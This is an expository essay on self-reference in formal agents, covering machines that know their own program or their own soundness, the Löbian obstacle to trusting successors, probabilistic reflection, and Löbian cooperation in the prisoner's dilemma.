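A theory has theorems but no impressions, so the theorem alone can't explain why a notion seems elusive to an agent. We also need a claim about how the agent represents its failure to define the notion. The theorem doesn't even imply that the agent would be puzzled, because the agent can prove that if any formula provably matched K on every sentence, the agent itself would be inconsistent. An agent that understood this might regard what it knows as exact but not definable by any single formula. Logicians regard arithmetical truth this way, and it doesn't seem vague to them.

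A computer program gives a better idea of what the missing claim could look like. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes an agent that Buck Shlegeris wrote to imitate some of the judgements people make about their experiences. The program stores each colour it "sees" as a number from 0 to 255, but its reasoning component, a theorem prover called Z3, receives only the differences between these numbers. It can therefore work out whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, or whether it was closer to the second or the third. When asked whether the fourth colour was 20, it answers "I don't know".

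The program judges that each colour has some absolute value, but it can't specify what the value is. It also concludes that another agent could have all its colours swapped and still agree with it about every comparison. Muehlhauser relates this to the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that experiences are hard to put into words because the mind loses information as it processes them and has no direct access to the facts about that loss.

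In the program, a limit on what the agent can work out leads it to make a judgement, and Marchal's explanation lacks such a connection. But the program's reasoning component only lacks numbers stored elsewhere in the same program, and passing them on would remove the difficulty, whereas the arithmetical agent already has a full description of its axioms and rules, and no further description would give it a definition of K. The numbers that the program can't state are also exact, so its colours are not vague even if they are ineffable.

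In an appendix, Shlegeris notes that many intuitions about consciousness feel "fuzzy and unclear", and that the program's logic can't easily represent this. For example, people casually assume that others see colours as they do, until they hear of the case of swapped colours and realise that their beliefs allow for it. The logic has no way to represent a belief that is held by default and given up when challenged. Shlegeris suggests that default logic or fuzzy logic might help. An agent that assigned probabilities to sentences about itself could be more or less confident that it knew something, but this would model uncertainty about where a sharp line lies rather than the lack of a sharp line.

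Other models of agents simply assume that some states are hard to express. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Dissolving the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, give some of their agents "moods", which arise when particular events coincide with related past experiences. They specify that moods are private and "ineffable in a natural language" rather than deriving this from a limit on what the agents can define.

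Shlegeris mentions one idea that could fill the gap, although he couldn't state it directly in the program's logic. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong proposed that people sometimes move from "I do not perceive that X is Y" to "I perceive that X is not Y". An agent with a similar habit might move from "I can find no exact definition of what I know" to "what I know has no exact boundary". Its own knowledge would then seem vague to it. The inference would be a mistake, since the boundary is exact. The agent would also regard arithmetical truth as vague, along with any notion it could define but hadn't yet. The impression of vagueness would come from the habit and a failed search for a definition, whether or not a definition existed.

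## What an agent must give up to define itself, 1967 to 2026

If an agent cannot define what it knows, we can still add an undefined symbol for its knowledge to its language and ask which axioms about that symbol the agent can accept together.

In the 1980s, the logician Stewart Shapiro introduced a language of this kind, which adds an operator for knowledge to the language of PA. Logicians usually write the operator as K, but we write it as J to avoid confusion with the knower, □p ∧ p. Jp means "I know p". An agent is still a list of sentences that some program can produce, and we stipulate that when an agent uses Jp, Jp is true exactly when p is on that agent's own list. An agent is sound exactly when Jp → p is true for every p. It knows that it is sound, one sentence at a time, when it knows Jp → p for every p.

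The stipulation makes J, like "I", describe whichever agent is using it, while Bew describes the same theory whoever uses it.

### "I am a machine, but I do not know which"

In 1967 Benacerraf answered Lucas by arguing that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that I am a machine, although in that case I may be unable to know which one. In the 1980s Reinhardt expressed this in symbols. Let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program number e lists, and let φ(x) be a formula with the variable x. Two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

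- ∃e J∀x(Jφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ). There is a particular program of which I know that it lists exactly the numbers x for which I know φ(x).
- J∃e∀x(Jφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ). I know that some program or other lists exactly the numbers x for which I know φ(x).

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives an example in which φ(x) is "program x runs forever". An agent that knows its own program can use it to work out a second program that lists all the programs the agent knows to run forever. An agent that accepts only the claim beginning with J∃e knows that such a list-making program exists but can't name it.

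As with the mathematician Peter, Reinhardt's result rules out the claim beginning with ∃e J, for at least some φ, if the agent knows that it is sound. Carlson proved in 2000 that such an agent can accept the other claim, which Reinhardt called the strong mechanistic thesis. The thesis is a little weaker than "I am a machine" suggests, because it covers one formula φ at a time and the agent never states in a single sentence that one program lists everything it knows.

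### Where the impossibility proof uses soundness

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2011) gives a short version of Reinhardt's argument. Suppose a machine knows arithmetic and logic, draws conclusions from what it knows, and is sound. Suppose also that, for a particular number e, it knows Jp ↔ p ∈ Wₑ for every sentence p, where p ∈ Wₑ means that program e lists the code of p. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence d for which PA proves d ↔ d ∉ Wₑ.

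1. Jd ↔ ¬d. The machine knows d exactly when program e lists d, and d denies that the program lists it.
2. Jd → d, because the machine is sound.
3. d. If d were false, line 1 would give Jd, and line 2 would then give d.
4. Jd. The machine knows all the premises of lines 1 to 3, so it can reach the conclusion itself.
5. ¬d, by lines 1 and 4. This contradicts line 3.

Only line 4 requires the machine to know that it is sound. If it is sound without knowing this, it cannot use line 2, and the argument ends at line 3. The sentence d is then true, but the machine never lists it. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's original assumptions included the machine's knowledge of its own soundness without stating it separately, so a machine might still be able to know its own program if it gave up that knowledge.

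### How to build each machine

Alexander builds a machine that knows it is sound by simplifying a method that Shapiro and Carlson used. The construction starts with axioms for arithmetic and knowledge, including Jp → p for every p.

1. Read Jp provisionally as "the axioms prove p, and p is true". This is not circular, because whether Jp is true depends only on the shorter sentence p and on what the axioms prove.
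2. Check that every axiom is true on this reading. For Jp → p there is nothing to do, since the reading already requires p to be true.
3. Whatever follows from true axioms is true. The words "and p is true" are therefore redundant, and Jp is true exactly when the axioms prove p.

A program can list everything the axioms prove, so this agent is a machine. The provisional reading has the same form as Marchal's knower. It supports the construction until the third step removes it.

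Carlson needed to include the strong mechanistic thesis among the axioms, which makes the second step difficult. On the provisional reading, the thesis is that some program lists the numbers for which φ(x) is both provable and true. A program can list the provable cases, but it cannot in general pick out the true ones. The truth condition would be redundant if all the axioms were true, but the second step is meant to prove that they are. Carlson solved this problem with deep theorems about the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the length of his proof to the requirement that his machines know their own truthfulness. The mechanistic thesis alone is easy to satisfy. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) shows that it holds for any agent whose knowledge a program can list, whatever else the agent accepts.

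Alexander uses a different method for the machine that knows its own program. The method is based on Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs.

1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms Σ(n). It contains arithmetic, the usual laws of knowledge apart from Jp → p, the statement "I know p if and only if program n lists p" for every p, and the statement that I know each of these axioms.
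2. A mechanical procedure turns n into a program that lists everything Σ(n) proves.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n already lists exactly what that new program lists.
4. For this n, the axioms about program n are true when Jp means "Σ(n) proves p". The other axioms are true as well, so the machine is sound.

The machine would be wrong about its own program for most values of n. With the right n it is correct, but it can't know that it is sound, because its J is provably equivalent to a formula of arithmetic and satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem. It therefore knows Jp → p only when it knows p.

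### Which machine knows itself?

With Feferman's formulas Bew and Bew*, an agent could not prove which of them described it. Alexander's machine proves statements of this kind, since each instance of Jp ↔ p ∈ Wₑ connects "what I know" with "what program e lists". Together, these instances correspond to Perry's discovery that he was the shopper with the torn sack. Carlson's agent is more like one of Lewis's gods. It can study its own program from outside and confirm every sentence that the program lists, but it can't conclude that the list is its own.

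However, both comparisons assume that J means "I know" to the machine, and the machine's theorems do not settle whether it does. A second machine could have all of the axioms of Alexander's machine except some of the induction axioms. It would still accept "Jp if and only if program e lists p", where e is the program of the original machine. If J means "I know", the second machine has false beliefs about itself, because it claims to know the missing axioms. But everything it accepts is true if J means "the original machine knows", and its theorems are the same on either reading. Baker imagined a program with this defect. It described another computer whenever it used "I".

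How the machine uses J could decide between the readings. A machine that adds Jp to its list because it has just added p treats J as a record of its own activity. But PA could safely do the same with a symbol for what set theory proves, so this habit alone doesn't show that J refers to the machine. If the machine also consults J when deciding whether to look something up or ask for help, J is connected to its behaviour as "I am making a mess" was connected to Perry's. The equivalence with program e describes the machine in the third person, and it becomes self-knowledge only if the machine already uses J as "I".

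### Machines that know about one another

Alexander's 2020 paper extends these results to infinitely many agents. Each agent has a separate symbol for each agent's knowledge, including its own, and a ranking places some agents below others. If the ranking has no infinite descending chain, two arrangements are possible, and every agent in both is sound.

| What an agent knows about | When agents know their own programs | When agents know that they are sound |
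|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked agents | Their programs, and that they are sound | Their programs, and that they are sound |
| Itself | Its program | That it is sound, and that it has some program |
| All other agents | Their programs | That they have some program |

An agent can thus know both the program and the soundness of an agent below it, but not of itself. The impossibility proof shows that this difference depends on what the observed machine knows, not on whether the observer is observing itself. An observer that knows another machine's program and knows that the machine is sound can derive d by lines 1 to 3. The contradiction arises at line 4 only if the observed machine knows the same premises, so the observer can know both things as long as the machine lacks one of them. An observer that knew no more than the machine would face the same limit as the machine itself.

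Alexander also considers rankings that descend forever, in which each agent vouches for one below it. If the agents' language can describe the computable ordinals and the agents know some basic facts about them, neither arrangement is possible for such a ranking. Without that vocabulary, some endless descents are possible. The proof is indirect and gives no example. If every endless descent failed, one could use the failures to define which rankings never descend forever, with only arithmetic and a truth predicate, which logicians know is impossible.

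### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical form of the problem in 2013, in a draft about agents that rewrite themselves. A controller, for example, might start a pump only when it has proved that doing so is safe. Suppose it could hand the job to a faster copy that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It has to decide whether to do so before the copy has found any proofs, so it cannot check them one by one. Instead, it must prove, for every possible action, that if the copy proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe without the copy.

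The controller faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to trust its future self. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a research project on this problem, notes that researchers usually treat the earlier and later agents as the same agent at different times, but that the broader question is when one intelligence can trust another. In the most obvious design, an agent can trust only a successor with a weaker theory. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the agent would then seem to lose a step of mathematical strength each time it rewrites itself.

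Carlson's agent knows Jp → p for every p, but this doesn't let it trust a copy of itself, which it has to describe as a program. To trust the copy, it would need to know "if program e lists p, then p" for every p, which Löb's theorem also rules out. The agent trusts what it calls "my knowledge" but can't extend that trust to an exact duplicate, because it can't prove that the duplicate's knowledge is the same as its own. Alexander's machine can prove this and so recognises the duplicate as its equal, but it can't trust either of them. An agent can therefore hold a first-person belief in its own soundness, but that belief doesn't help it hand over a task.

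### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with degrees of belief. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the outcome a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Their agent assigns every sentence p a probability P(p), and its language contains a symbol for these probabilities. The reflection principle is that for all numbers a and b,

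if a < P(p) < b, then P("a < P(p) < b") = 1.

If the agent gives a sentence probability 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows how allowing this uncertainty avoids paradox, using the sentence w, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

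1. If P(w) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was. This is what w says, so P(w) would be 1.
2. If P(w) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that w was false, so P(w) would be 0.
3. P(w) is therefore exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(w) is extremely close to 0.3, and it gives a probability of 0.3 to the possibility that P(w) is slightly less.

A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, but it gives no way to compute one. In the discussion under the post, a coauthor of the draft accepts the lack of exact statements as a small loss, since programmers also avoid relying on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

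A commenter there raised two objections. One was that the theorem, as the draft stated it, was trivial, because an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The draft had misprinted the theorem, which was meant to cover sentences that mention P, as its proof did. The trivial assignment fails for these sentences. For example, let g be the sentence "P(g) is below 0.5". If P(g) were 0, the agent would be certain of g, and if P(g) were 1, it would be certain that g was false.

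The commenter's other objection was that the paper had not shown the assignment to be definable in the agent's language. Correcting the misprint does not answer this. An assignment can exist without any formula that defines it, and the paper adds the symbol P to the language just as Shapiro added his knowledge operator. The agent gains a word for its own degrees of belief that is accurate to within any margin, but no definition of them. Like J, the word refers to whichever agent uses it, so the gain can count as first-person if the agent uses the word to refer to itself.

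An agent can also know its own probabilities accurately without trusting them. Suppose the agent took it as given that P(w) was slightly below 0.3. It would then be certain of w, because w is the claim that P(w) is below 0.3, and so it would disagree with the probability it had just attributed to itself.

Another commenter suggested a case in which the agent chooses badly. Let g now be the sentence "P(g) is below 0.1", which makes P(g) exactly 0.1. Option A pays 10 if g is false and nothing if g is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B pays 5. The reflection principle places little constraint on what an agent believes about actions it is sure not to take, so an agent that is certain it will choose B may believe that g would probably be true if it chose A. A then looks worth less than 5, and the agent chooses B. Someone else who had tried to apply the theory to decisions reported similar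 difficulties.

*How to express self-referential probability* handles paradoxical sentences by adapting a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth. In the resulting theory, the agent avoids claiming too much about itself, but it can sometimes say only that the probability of such a sentence is at least 0 and at most 1.

### Trusting a later self without a proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also give up the demand for proof. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, and one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The paper's notation separates "I" from a description with unusual care. The symbol π* stands for the agent's own policy, meaning what it does in each situation. To the agent, the statement that π* selects action a in situation o means something like "I do a". Special quotation marks show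 when the policy is instead described from outside, for instance as a table of situations and actions. An agent that doesn't yet know the table can still consider "I do a" as a possibility.

An example from the paper shows that the scope of "I do a" can affect the choice. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again after someone tells it that this is the second time. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above two thirds to having pressed red the first time, red now has the higher expected payoff. The agent treats its earlier choice as a separate fact about the world, because "I press green" covers only the present situation. If the two occasions looked the same to the agent, a single decision would settle both, and it would choose green.

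The main theorem says that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its own later actions. The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the output of its decision rule, which is a belief about what kind of procedure it is. It must also expect the rule's choice to be at least as good as the best one it can find by considering the options directly. In the paper's analogy, this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The paper therefore assumes that the agent has both a description of itself and confidence in what it describes, the combination that Reinhardt ruled out for knowledge. The proof also covers only self-modifications that each change the response to one situation. Demski and colleagues note that their agents need to reason about their own expectations, and that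 the system of Christiano and his co-authors could handle this but isn't feasible to compute.

They would prefer to build on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes longer. At any moment it has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed them all would be far longer than any sentence on the list. An agent using it therefore has no probability yet for a complete statement of its current beliefs. Quining lets a program reproduce its own text, but that text may be much shorter than the beliefs the program has computed. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed additional rules to extend the probabilities to these larger sentences.

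### Soundness held outside the logic

An agent can also leave its logic unchanged and believe, outside the logic, that it is sound. Soundness depends on what the logic's sentences are about, and rules for manipulating sentences can't guarantee that the sentences match it. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from the rules it has and still misjudge a game. On this view, every agent that acts on its conclusions already assumes this match, so it may as well assume it when an equal supplies the proof.

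The outside belief seems to contribute little. If it influences the agent's conclusions, the agent is in effect using a larger theory, made up of its original logic L and the statement that whatever L proves is true. If L is sound, so is this larger theory, but it can prove only L's soundness, not its own. The agent can therefore trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that shares its outside belief. If the belief doesn't influence the agent's conclusions, the agent behaves exactly like the controller that could not hand over its pump.

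A defender can reply that a successor may believe anything, provided that it delivers valid proofs in L. A program could enforce this by checking each proof before anyone acts on it, which may be good enough for many purposes. But the obstacle remains, because the controller could always accept a proof it had checked and needed a reason to rely on proofs it had not yet seen.

The proposal does identify something that formal definitions leave out. An agent that acts on each proof as it finds it relies on its own proofs without stating that they are sound. Agents with different theories can all have this habit, and each then relies on itself, much as everyone in Perry's belief state looks in their own cart. In that respect the habit is more clearly first-person than any formula. But the agent has not defined a notion, and the habit gives it no statement that it could use in a plan or check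 against its other beliefs.

### Logics designed around Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) proposes changing the laws of knowledge and belief. One step in the proof of Löb's theorem uses positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows p knows that they know it. S4 and S5 contain both this principle and factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true. If we add the self-referential sentences that Löb's proof requires, both logics imply that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The standard logic of belief fails in a similar way, because it combines positive introspection with the rule that beliefs are consistent.

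Ahrenbach considers self-referential sentences essential for modelling people or advanced artificial agents, so he gives up positive introspection. His two logics keep factivity for knowledge and consistency for belief. In the stronger one, an agent never believes p while also believing that it does not know p. This gives the agent a weak form of self-knowledge, but it can still know something without knowing that it does.

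The change does not protect knowledge from paradox. Ahrenbach uses a small model to show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, but both of his logics keep factivity and the rule that the agent knows whatever it proves. The Knower paradox requires only these two principles and a sentence n equivalent to "I do not know n", so it still arises without positive introspection.

An agent that uses one of these logics therefore gives up part of its knowledge about what it knows, and still cannot reason consistently about the simplest sentence about its own knowledge. To admit n, it would also have to give up factivity or the rule.

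Ahrenbach also discusses researchers who keep Löb's theorem and abandon factivity. Bárász and others in 2014, and Andrew Critch in 2016, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose programs A and B reason in PA, and each cooperates exactly when it proves that the other will. Let a be "A cooperates" and b be "B cooperates". The rules are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

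1. □(a ∧ b) → □b ∧ □a. Whoever can prove both statements can prove each of them.
2. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b). This follows from line 1 and the two rules.
3. a ∧ b. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 2.

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that limits the length of the proofs, so the programs don't have to search forever. Neither program has to assume that whatever it proves is true. A program playing against an exact copy of itself doesn't have to recognise the copy as its equal either, because it can prove from the copy's code that the copy will cooperate.
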